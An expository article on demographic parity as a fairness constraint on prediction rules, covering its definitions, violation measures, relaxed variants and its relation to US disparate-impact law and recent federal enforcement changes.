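# Demographic parity as a constraint on prediction rules

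## Prediction rules, sensitive groups and output distributions

Demographic parity is a condition on prediction rules, which are functions that turn a person's features into a decision, a score or a number. A rule satisfies the condition when its outputs have the same distribution in every group defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. If a bank scores loan applicants, for example, women's and men's scores must have the same average, the same spread and the same share above any given value. The condition comes from the study of algorithmic fairness, which tries to define mathematically what it would mean for an automated decision not to discriminate. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, call demographic parity arguably the most studied criterion in that field and attribute this to its simplicity.

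Demographic parity is simple to state, but finding the functions that satisfy it is harder and requires a few objects from probability theory.

### People, groups and outcomes

A person drawn at random from a population has features X, such as exam results, years of work or a postcode; a sensitive attribute S, which identifies the person's group; and an outcome Y, which the rule is meant to predict. S takes a few values, here usually 1 and 2. It can also represent several traits at once, with one value for each combination of, say, sex and race.

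In one of Divol and Gaucher's examples, X is a job candidate's skill and Y is the salary that the market currently pays such a candidate. In another, Y is whether a human recruiter would consider the candidate qualified. Past discrimination may have shaped both the salaries and the recruiter's opinion, so neither outcome is a neutral measure of merit. A rule that predicts these outcomes accurately will reproduce any effects of that discrimination.

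A probability distribution over the triples (X, S, Y) represents the population. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, compare such a distribution to a fixed table with one row per person. They also note that the table doesn't capture changes in the population or the effect a prediction can have on the outcome, as when a school helps a student because a model has flagged a risk of dropping out.

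The two parts of this distribution that matter most for parity are the group share pₛ, which is the probability that S = s, and μₛ, the distribution of the features X within group s. Chzhen (2023) stresses in *Demographic parity constraint for algorithmic fairness* that Y does not appear in the constraint. Y matters only for the rule's accuracy.

In a fictitious example, two equally large groups of applicants take an entrance test, so p₁ = p₂ = 1/2, and X is the test score. The scores are normal (bell-shaped), with mean 60 and standard deviation 10 in group 1 and mean 50 and standard deviation 5 in group 2. The outcome Y is later performance on the same scale. The test is equally informative about both groups, in that people who score x go on to perform at x on average in either group. Because the groups differ in spread as well as in average, adding ten points to every score in group 2 would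 not make the two distributions equal.

### Decisions, scores and numerical predictions

A yes/no rule has only two outputs, 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". A score is a number that ranks people or summarizes a risk, and someone must then decide how to use it. A numerical prediction estimates the outcome itself, such as a salary or a first-year grade average. Scores and numerical predictions are both functions with real-number outputs, and the study of such functions as predictors is called regression. The study of yes/no rules is called classification.

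A cut-off turns a score into a decision. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, body mass index (weight divided by the square of height) is a score, and "above 30" is a yes/no rule based on it. In practice, people often want the score itself. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) note in *Fair Regression* that decision makers in lending, admissions and hiring mostly work with estimates of a continuous quantity, and that practitioners often resist tools that recommend a yes or a no because such tools limit their autonomy.

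In the running example, a cut-off of 65 is half a standard deviation above the mean of group 1 and three standard deviations above the mean of group 2. About 30.9% of group 1 pass, compared with about 0.13% of group 2. Although everyone faced the same test and the same cut-off, 99.6% of the successful applicants come from group 1.

### Four tools for comparing outputs

The distribution function F of an output gives, for each value t, the share of people whose output is at most t. For the test scores, F₁(65) = 0.691 and F₂(65) = 0.9987, which are the shares of the two groups rejected at the cut-off. The distribution function determines the distribution of a real-valued output, so two groups have the same output distribution exactly when their distribution functions agree at every t.

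Conversely, the quantile function Q takes a share u between 0 and 1 and returns the smallest value t with F(t) ≥ u. For u = 0.9 it returns 72.8 in group 1 and 56.4 in group 2, so nine in ten members of each group score at or below their group's value. The two functions can also be combined to match scores across groups. F₁ turns a score of 72.8 into a rank within group 1, and Q₂ turns that rank into the corresponding score in group 2, so Q₂(F₁(72.8)) = 56.4. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, use this operation to build fair predictors, which find a person's rank within the group and return an adjusted value for that rank.

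The pushforward of μ by f, written f♯μ, is the distribution of f's output when its input has distribution μ. It gives a set A of outputs the probability that μ gives to the inputs that f sends into A, so (f♯μ)(A) = μ(f⁻¹(A)). For example, suppose an input equals −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and f squares it. The output is then 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. An input that equals 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each has the same pushforward under squaring, although the two input distributions are different. For a rule f that uses only X, demographic parity requires f♯μ₁ = f♯μ₂, which can hold even when the groups' input distributions μ₁ and μ₂ differ.

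The same requirement can be stated as statistical independence. An output is independent of S when learning a person's group does not change the probabilities of that person's outputs. In the running example, 15.5% of all applicants pass, so under independence 15.5% of each group would pass. The actual rates are 30.9% and 0.13%. As Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Fairness Through Awareness*, independence also means that the output gives no information about the group. But with the cut-off at 65, a pass nearly proves that an applicant belongs to group 1.

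### The best predictor without the constraint

To say what parity costs, one needs to know what a rule could achieve without it. The usual yardstick is squared error, the average of (Y − f(X))². The function that makes this as small as possible is the average outcome among people with the same features,

η(x) = E[Y | X = x].

Barocas and colleagues describe it as a kind of lookup table, with an average outcome for every setting of the features. That nothing beats it follows from a short calculation. Write Y − f(X) as the sum of Y − η(X) and η(X) − f(X), and square. Among people with the same features, Y − η(X) averages zero, so the cross term disappears, which leaves

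E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − η(X))²] + E[(η(X) − f(X))²].

The first term on the right is noise that no choice of f can remove. The second is zero when f = η and positive when f differs from η for more than a negligible share of people. If parity rules out η, the accuracy lost to the constraint is the smallest value the second term can take under parity. In the running example η(x) = x, so the unconstrained best predictor returns the test score. When Y is 0 or 1, η(x) is the probability that Y = 1 given the features, and the yes/no rule with the fewest errors accepts whenever that probability is above one half.

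The rules discussed so far take only X as input and are called group-blind. A rule is still group-blind if its designers used S to build it, as long as applying it doesn't require S. A group-aware rule f(x, s) can also take the group as input, and the best unconstrained rule of this kind is η(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s]. Researchers treat the two settings separately, partly because the answers differ and partly because, as Divol and Gaucher observe, the law may forbid direct use of the attribute, or the attribute may be unavailable at prediction time.

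The technical papers call these settings "awareness" and "unawareness", which can mislead a reader who goes back to the source. Dwork and colleagues used "awareness" to mean knowledge of how similar two individuals are for the task at hand, expressed as a distance between them, rather than access to a group label.

### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

A group-blind rule can violate parity even though it does not use S. In the running example, the cut-off rule takes only the test score, but its acceptance rates are 30.9% and 0.13% because the scores have different distributions in the two groups. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) makes the general point about η(x), which never takes S as an input but can still produce different distributions of predictions wherever the features differ between groups.

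There is also a less visible route. For two groups, the two versions of the best predictor obey

η(x) = P(S = 1 | X = x) · η(x, 1) + P(S = 2 | X = x) · η(x, 2).

So the group-blind predictor is an average of the two group-specific averages, weighted by the probability of each group given the features. Suppose the market pays members of group 1 an average of 50,000 and members of group 2 an average of 40,000 for the same skills. A CV that comes from group 1 with probability 0.9 gets a predicted salary of 49,000. A CV that shows the same skills but comes from group 1 with probability 0.1 gets 41,000. The difference of 8,000 comes entirely from details that indicate the group and are unrelated to skill.

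Such details, known as proxies, are easy to find. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, mention hair length and names as obvious proxies, and zip code, language use and grade average as ones that look more innocent and are also useful for prediction. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) adds surnames and occupations. Removing only the strongest proxies has a limited effect, because many weak ones together can still reveal a person's group. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed within each group, and the group means of each feature are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best guess of a person's group is then right 54% of the time with one feature, 84% with a hundred, and about 98% with four hundred.

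Barocas and colleagues conclude that the sensitive attribute is generally redundant in a large set of features, so a learning algorithm without access to it can learn essentially the same function from the others. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, institutions often screen for proxies by keeping green, yellow and red lists of variables, but it is unclear where to draw the lines between the colours so that they suit different demographic groups. Parity avoids judging inputs one by one because it constrains the output.

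### Where the constraint comes from

The idea predates its use in machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace a forerunner to the American debate over educational and employment tests that followed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1971 Darlington, a researcher in that debate, set out four possible criteria for a fair test, including zero correlation between test score and group. Darlington discussed this criterion only briefly. Hutchinson and Mitchell identify it as modern demographic parity, but the match is slightly loose because, with two groups, zero correlation makes only the average scores equal.

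Machine-learning papers usually credit the constraint to Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy (2009), in *Building classifiers with independency constraints*. They observed that a classifier trained on data with an undesirable dependence on a binary attribute carries that dependence into its predictions, and they looked for an accurate model whose predictions are independent of the attribute. Dwork and colleagues called the condition "statistical parity" and described it as requiring the people who receive any given classification to have the same demographics as the whole population. They also argued that the condition is not sufficient for fairness, because a rule can meet it and still treat individuals badly.

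Demographic parity has since acquired other names. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness. Some authors call it "disparate impact", which is also a legal term with a different meaning.

Most of the early work dealt with yes/no decisions. Agarwal and colleagues report that researchers who studied numerical predictions often required something weaker than full independence, such as a lack of correlation; their own 2019 method aimed at full independence. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) derived a formula for the most accurate group-aware rule that satisfies parity. Divol and Gaucher (2024) characterised the most accurate group-blind rule for two groups, but found no such explicit formula. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) covers measures of accuracy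 other than squared error. Wang and colleagues (2026) and Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, allow controlled departures from exact parity.

The constant function, which gives everybody the same output, satisfies the constraint in every population but predicts nothing. Chzhen and Schreuder remarked that describing all the other functions that satisfy it is not easy, and that for group-blind rules it was not even obvious that useful ones exist. What does equality of whole distributions require beyond equal averages or equal acceptance rates, and how does it relate to what the law forbids? Which rules satisfy it when they may use the group label, and which when they may not? How much accuracy does the best of them lose, and what happens to a particular person, such as a member of group 2 with a test score of 70? Since nobody knows the full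 distribution of (X, S, Y), how can anyone learn such a rule from a sample, or check that a rule already in use complies?

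## What equal output distributions require, and the weaker versions

For a group-blind rule f and two groups, demographic parity is the condition

(f(X) | S = 1) =ᵈ (f(X) | S = 2),

where =ᵈ means "has the same distribution as". A group-aware rule has to meet the same condition with f(X, S) in place of f(X). When outputs are real numbers, there are several equivalent ways to write it:

- The distribution functions agree: P(f(X) ≤ t | S = 1) = P(f(X) ≤ t | S = 2) for every t.
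- The quantile functions agree, so a person at a given rank in group 1 gets the same output as a person at that rank in group 2.
- Each group matches the whole population: P(f(X) ≥ z | S = s) = P(f(X) ≥ z) for every group s and every z. *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World* (2021) states the condition this way, following Agarwal and colleagues.
- The output f(X) is independent of S.

The output is independent of S exactly when the two groups have the same output distribution. If the groups' output distributions are ν₁ and ν₂, the distribution in the whole population is the mixture p₁ν₁ + p₂ν₂. If ν₁ = ν₂, the mixture equals both, so the output is independent of S. Conversely, if the output is independent of S, each group's distribution equals the mixture, so ν₁ = ν₂.

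By Bayes' rule, independence also implies the version Dwork and colleagues gave: if women are 40% of applicants, they are also 40% of those who score above 90 and 40% of those who score between 20 and 30.

### Yes/no rules

The acceptance rate in each group fully determines the output distribution of a yes/no rule. Demographic parity therefore means equal acceptance rates across groups, which is how Divol and Gaucher interpret it in classification. Mean parity is equivalent, because the average of an output that is always 0 or 1 is the share of ones. Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Pati (2024) note in *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* that the two definitions coincide in this case.

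Once there are three possible outputs, two groups can have the same average output but different distributions. Suppose a college can reject an applicant (0), put the applicant on a waiting list (1/2) or offer a place (1). It puts all of group 1 on the waiting list, then offers places to half of group 2 and rejects the other half. The average output is 1/2 in both groups, but nobody in group 1 has a place.

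### Equal averages and equal rates at one cut-off

Full parity implies equal averages and equal acceptance rates at any single cut-off. Neither of these weaker conditions implies full parity or the other.

On the entrance test, for example, a cut-off of 40 on the raw scores is two standard deviations below the mean in both groups (60 − 2 × 10 and 50 − 2 × 5), so it accepts 97.7% of each. No other cut-off gives equal rates, and the group averages still differ by ten points.

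Subtracting five points from every score in group 1 and adding five to every score in group 2 gives both groups an average of 55. A cut-off of 55 then accepts 50% of each group. A cut-off of 65 accepts 15.9% of group 1 and 2.3% of group 2, a gap of 13.6 percentage points. A cut-off of 45 accepts 84.1% of group 1 and 97.7% of group 2, a gap of the same size in group 2's favour.

This cancellation is what equal averages amount to. The difference between two averages is a signed area between the distribution functions,

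E[f(X) | S = 1] − E[f(X) | S = 2] = ∫ (F₂(t) − F₁(t)) dt,

and F₂(t) − F₁(t) is group 1's lead in acceptance rate when the cut-off is t. Under mean parity, one group's leads at some cut-offs offset its deficits at others. If the distribution functions are continuous, the rates must also agree at some cut-off within the range of scores. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, give a more general result for scores between 0 and 1, which is that some cut-off has a rate gap exactly equal to the gap in averages.

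Mean parity also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the college pays a scholarship of 100 dollars for every point above 65 on the recentred scores. Group 1 receives an average of about 83 dollars per applicant and group 2 about 4 dollars, although both groups have the same average score. Full parity would prevent this, because any payment computed from the score alone would have the same distribution in both groups.

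### Parity at every cut-off

*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) uses "strong demographic parity" to mean that the score is independent of the group, and plain "demographic parity" to mean that the yes/no decision is. A score satisfies the strong version exactly when every cut-off accepts the same share of each group, so for scores the strong version is the full condition of equal output distributions. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) similarly separates "strong" from "weak" demographic fairness for continuous outputs, where the strong form implies the weak one but not the reverse.

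The distinction matters when the people who build a score don't choose the cut-off. Han and colleagues mention college admissions, where the cut-off changes from year to year with the numbers of applicants and places. If the score is independent of the group, so is any decision that depends only on the score, whether it uses a cut-off chosen later, price bands, or a lottery with better odds for higher scores. Parity at one cut-off, which the raw test scores have at 40, doesn't guarantee parity in other decisions based on the score.

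The guarantee requires the same cut-off for everyone. Han and colleagues also give the example of doctors who adjust a diagnostic threshold to a patient's family history, which the guarantee does not seem to cover. The decision then depends on family history as well as the score, so if family histories differ between the groups, diagnosis rates can differ too, even when the score satisfies parity.

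### Measuring a violation

Few rules in use satisfy parity exactly, so researchers measure how far a rule departs from it, usually as the difference between the highest and lowest group acceptance rates. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) treats a difference below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, but describes this threshold as a research convention rather than a legal standard.

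The convention is a poor guide when few people are accepted. On the recentred scores, a cut-off of 75 accepts 2.3% of group 1 and about 0.003% of group 2. The difference is only 0.023, but members of group 1 are about 700 times as likely to be accepted. The ratio of the two rates, which the American four-fifths guideline uses, would show this disparity.

Other measures compare whole distributions. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the distribution functions,

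K = supₜ |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|,

which is also the largest acceptance-rate gap that any cut-off could produce. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) uses it to define ε-statistical parity, where the distance may be at most ε. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the whole population instead. With two groups, F₁ differs from the overall distribution function by p₂ times the gap between the groups, so if the groups are equally large the same rule gets a figure half as big. Tolerances from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

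Total variation distance is the largest difference between two groups' probabilities of receiving an output in the same set, taken over all sets of outputs. These include sets such as "between 48 and 62" that a single cut-off can't define. The distance equals half the area between the two groups' density curves.

The Wasserstein distance compares people at the same rank. For real-valued outputs, Wang and colleagues use the standard formula

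Wₚ = (∫₀¹ |Q₁(u) − Q₂(u)|ᵖ du)^(1/p).

W₁ is the average gap between the two groups' scores at the same rank, W₂ is the root-mean-square gap, and W∞, the limiting case, is the largest gap. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, W₁ also equals the acceptance-rate gap averaged over all cut-offs. Both averages equal the area between the groups' distribution functions, since horizontal slices of that area are score gaps at each rank and vertical slices are acceptance-rate gaps at each cut-off.

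For the entrance test, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Raw scores | Both averages moved to 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate gap at a cut-off of 40 | 0 | 0.065 |
| Rate gap at a cut-off of 55 | 0.533 | 0 |
| Rate gap at a cut-off of 65 | 0.307 | 0.136 |
| Gap in averages | 10 points | 0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0.541 | 0.161 |
| Total variation distance | 0.547 | 0.323 |
| W₁ | 10.08 points | 3.99 points |
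| W₂ | 11.18 points | 5 points |

Both sets of scores violate parity, yet each has a zero in its column. The zeros appear only for the rate gap at a single cut-off and the gap in averages, because the other measures are zero only under full parity.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov, total variation and W₁ distances can still give very different measures of how serious a violation is. If everyone in group 1 scores 0.50 and everyone in group 2 scores 0.51, the first two distances are both 1, their maximum, while W₁ is 0.01. The first two reflect how many people would need different outputs, but not how different those outputs would need to be. W₁ does reflect the size of the differences, so a few extreme outputs can make it large. If one person in a thousand in group 1 gets a predicted salary ten million higher than the person at the same rank in group 2, and everyone else matches, W₁ is 10,000 while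 the other two distances are at most 0.001.

Wasserstein distances also change with the units of the output. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) add in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* that methods based on these distances can be sensitive to outliers and heavy tails. The choice among W₁, W₂ and W∞ also matters. A W₁ tolerance of four points would pass the recentred test scores, even though the two groups' 99th percentiles are 11.6 points apart.

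### The critique of ΔDP

Han and colleagues criticize two measures that researchers often call ΔDP. One is the difference between the groups' average scores, and the other is the difference between their acceptance rates at a fixed cut-off. They object that either can be zero even when parity fails, so researchers who use them to compare methods may favor the wrong ones.

Two groups can have the same average score but different acceptance rates. For example, four people in one group might score 0.4 and one 0.9, while all six people in the other score 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.45 accepts one person in five from the first group and everyone in the second. Acceptance rates can also be equal at one cut-off and unequal at another. If one group has scores of 0.35 and 0.55 and the other has 0.45 and 0.65, a cut-off of 0.5 accepts one person from each group, but a cut-off of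 0.6 accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second.

The same thing happened with trained models. Han and colleagues trained neural networks on the Adult data set, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. With race as the sensitive attribute, an ordinary network gave the groups average scores that differed by 20.0 percentage points, the usual measure of disparity. Adding a penalty on this difference during training reduced it to 0.8 points, while accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 85.3%.

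However, the gap in acceptance rates fell only from 19.3 to 14.2 points, and W₁ only from 20.0 to 10.8. For the ordinary network, W₁ equalled the gap in averages, which happens only when one group's acceptance rate is at least as high as the other's at every cut-off. After the penalty, the two measures differed widely, so the distribution functions must have crossed. Much of the reduction in the gap in averages came from one group's higher acceptance rates at some cut-offs offsetting its lower rates at others, as in the recentred test scores.

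Another method trained the network against a second network, which was trained to predict a person's group from the score. This reduced W₁ to 2.6 points, but accuracy fell to 80.0%. Han and colleagues conclude that earlier work underestimated the tension between parity and accuracy. Their results support this for Adult, though the size of the loss also depends on how well each method was tuned. On a newer census data set with sex as the attribute, the penalty on averages left both the gap in averages and W₁ at 1.6 points, so the gap in averages did not understate the difference between the distributions there.

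Han and colleagues propose replacing ΔDP with the area between the density curves, which is twice the total variation distance, or the area between the distribution functions, which is W₁. The area between densities has the advantage that rescaling the scores does not change it. But on Adult with sex as the attribute, the network trained against an adversary had a W₁ of only 0.56 points and an average density area of 0.88 out of a possible 2, with a standard deviation of 0.43 between runs. The network probably gave many people nearly the same score, so tiny shifts separated the density curves. W₁ seems the safer default for scores that have a meaningful scale. For a yes/no rule whose cut-off will never change, the difference in acceptance rates is already an exact measure.

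### Several groups, intersecting groups and continuous attributes

With more than two groups, exact parity requires f(X) to have the same distribution in all of them, but there is more than one way to combine the pairwise comparisons into a measure of violation. Wang and colleagues limit the largest distance between any two groups, while Han and colleagues average over all pairs. Suppose nine of ten groups have identical output distributions and the tenth is at distance 0.2 from each of them. The largest distance is 0.2, but the average is only 0.04 because just 9 of the 45 pairs differ, so averaging can hide the different treatment of a single group.

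People also belong to several kinds of group at once. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population split evenly by sex and by race, with the two independent of each other. A rule accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

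The rule satisfies parity by sex and by race, but its violation is as large as possible for combinations of the two. The decision is independent of each attribute separately but completely determined by both together. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

The remedy is to let S be the pair (sex, race), which gives four groups. Parity across the four implies parity for each attribute, because the output distribution for women is a mixture of those for black women and white women, and if those two are identical, the mixture is identical to them. This becomes difficult with more attributes, because ten yes/no attributes produce 1,024 groups, many of which will contain few people or none.

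Only a rule that gives everyone the same output could satisfy parity for every conceivable subgroup, because the people a rule rejects are themselves a subgroup with an acceptance rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues instead fix a class of subgroups in advance, defined by protected attributes alone. They then multiply the gap between a subgroup's acceptance rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population, and limit the product. This makes the requirement checkable from data in principle, but it gives small groups less protection. For example, if a subgroup makes up 1% of the population and its acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, the product is only 0.005.

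For a continuous sensitive attribute such as age, independence requires the same output distribution at (almost) every age. But the data may include only one person, or nobody, of any exact age, so groups cannot be compared directly. Dividing people into those under and over 40 restores two groups, but parity between them permits a rule that favours 39-year-olds over 20-year-olds, provided that outputs among older people vary to the same extent.

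Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, avoid the division by working with averages. Their measure is

DPVar = Var(E[f(X) | A]),

where A is the sensitive attribute, which may be continuous and have many components. It measures how much the average prediction varies with A and is zero exactly under mean parity. With two groups whose average outputs are m₁ and m₂, it reduces to p₁p₂(m₁ − m₂)², which is 25 for the raw test scores and 0 for the recentred ones.

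### Asking for less than full parity

Several papers from 2026 argue that full parity is often too strict a requirement for numerical predictions. Petrulionyte and colleagues point out that when the concern is a systematic difference in averages, full parity also restricts the spread, tails and shape of the distributions, which can reduce accuracy without addressing that concern. Their example is a job recommendation system. It should not direct some demographic groups towards lower salaries on average, but groups may differ in how much they value remote work, flexible hours or a short commute, so requiring identical distributions of recommendations could make the system less useful to everyone.

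The example is only partly convincing. If such preferences affect the salaries people are offered, they can change the average as well as the spread, and it is unclear why only the change in spread should be acceptable. Petrulionyte and colleagues themselves warn that mean parity does not control variances or tails, and that it cannot replace full parity where equal distributions are required.

The accuracy gained by weakening full parity can also be small. In the entrance-test example, mean parity adds at least 25 to the squared error, because the best a group-aware rule can do is move everyone by five points. The most accurate group-aware rule with full parity adds 31.25. Choosing mean parity to avoid the extra 6.25 leaves group 1 seven times as likely as group 2 to score above 65. That might be acceptable for a prediction used to set budgets, where only group totals matter, but it would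 be hard to defend for a score that decides who gets one of a few places.

A different approach asks for parity only where decisions happen. Charpentier and colleagues choose cut-offs z₁, …, z_M and shares ℓ₁, …, ℓ_M, and require

P(f(X, S) ≤ zₘ | S = s) = ℓₘ

for every group s and every m. With one cut-off, this is acceptance-rate parity with the rate fixed in advance, and adding cut-offs brings it closer to full parity. Charpentier and colleagues argue that regulators already think in these terms. British and European rules on pay reporting ask for medians and quartiles, and American lending audits usually compare approval rates. The condition also survives a change of scale, as long as the cut-offs change with it.

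Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require parity at all cut-offs above a chosen level. A rule g satisfies their condition for a threshold α and a share p if

P(g(X, S) ≤ t | S = s) is the same for every group s, for all t ≥ α,

and if this probability equals p at t = α. So a share 1 − p of each group lies above α, and the outputs above α have the same distribution in every group. Below α the groups may differ. Full parity is the limiting case in which p = 0 and α goes to minus infinity. Le Nhat and colleagues have in mind a hospital that monitors patients with a high predicted risk, and a housing authority that serves only the applicants at the top of its list. In both cases, differences among people far below the threshold may have no consequences.

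For the entrance test, suppose p is 0.9 and α is 64.6, halfway between the two groups' 90th percentiles. The most accurate rule that satisfies the condition gives each person in the top tenth of a group the average of the two groups' scores at that person's rank. Everyone else keeps their original score, capped at 64.6. This rule adds about 11 to the squared error, roughly a third of what full parity adds. Any cut-off above 64.6 accepts the same share of both groups.

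This rule gives a score of exactly 64.6 to everyone in group 1 whose original score was between 64.6 and 72.8, about 22% of the group, so it no longer distinguishes between them. It also guarantees equal acceptance rates only at the current cut-off. If the college later finds more places and lowers the cut-off to 60, it will accept 50% of group 1 and 10% of group 2.

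## Disparate impact, disparate treatment and the true outcome

Technical papers often justify equal acceptance rates by pointing to disparate impact. Under this doctrine in American law, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on a protected group. Demographic parity resembles the first step of a disparate-impact case, but it leaves out the later steps, which concern the reasons for a disparity.

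### From Griggs to the three-step test

The disparate-impact doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power's power station in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them black. The company openly kept black workers in its Labor Department until 2 July 1965, when Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, took effect. The best-paid jobs in Labor paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four departments that employed only whites. In 1965 the company dropped this policy but began to require a high-school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so the tests would have screened out about half of them.

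The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, and the appeals court upheld the requirements for that reason. The Supreme Court reversed because both requirements disqualified black applicants at a substantially higher rate and the company had not shown that either was significantly related to performance in the jobs. White employees who joined before the diploma requirement had continued to do their work satisfactorily and win promotions. The Court held that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", whatever the employer intended. But it added that nobody is entitled to a job regardless of qualifications, and that Congress wanted to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", so a disparity alone did not make a requirement unlawful.

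The later history appears in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a hostile but detailed account from the Justice Department unit that advises federal agencies on the law. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about a salmon cannery in Alaska, the Supreme Court refused to infer disparate impact merely from the high share of nonwhite workers in the cannery jobs and their low share in the other jobs. Plaintiffs had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. The Court also made plaintiffs carry the burden of persuasion on whether the practice had a business justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress overrode the ruling on the burden of persuasion but kept the requirement to identify a specific practice. A case that reaches trial now has three steps:

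1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

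The counterpart of disparate impact in European Union law is indirect discrimination. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000, for example, prohibits apparently neutral practices that put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

### The four-fifths guideline

Title VII does not specify how large a disparity has to be to count as disparate impact. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under these Guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate for any group that is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

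The Guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller disparity can count if it is statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Suppose an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women. The ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would have raised it to 0.8.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, describe the guideline as a rule of thumb that allows some deviation from parity, but note that vendors of algorithmic hiring tools treat it as a hard constraint. The online demonstration of AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for auditing predictive models, reports statistical parity as satisfied whenever the ratio meets the guideline.

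Under the Guidelines, an employer should validate any procedure that has an adverse impact, for example by collecting data showing that it predicts important elements of work behavior. The second step of the legal analysis therefore involves the outcome Y, which is not part of the definition of demographic parity.

### Federal enforcement since 2025

The disparate-impact provisions of Title VII are still in force, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money. The EEOC decided to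 stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The Federal Trade Commission also gave up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Education Department followed in July 2026 and will now treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

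The most far-reaching legal argument is the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026, which the Justice Department presented as helping to carry out the executive order. The opinion concludes that the 1978 Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so push employers toward decisions based on race. It would keep the three steps but make them much harder for plaintiffs:

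- Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would be presumptively job-related, and an employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.
- Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity.
- They would also have to prove that an alternative is equally effective, and reasonable doubt about its cost or effectiveness would count in the employer's favor.

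On this reading, a disparity matters only as evidence of probable intentional discrimination. This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court said that Congress had directed the Act at the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation behind them. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on later decisions in which the Court took a narrower view, and courts may yet accept its reading.

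For now, the opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring point out, and employers can still face liability. An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* says that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the Guidelines. The federal regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines, and it would not change Title VII itself. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed using its reporting power to abolish the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports,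 in which employers and other organizations give the make-up of their workforces by race and sex. Disparities would be harder to detect without these data.

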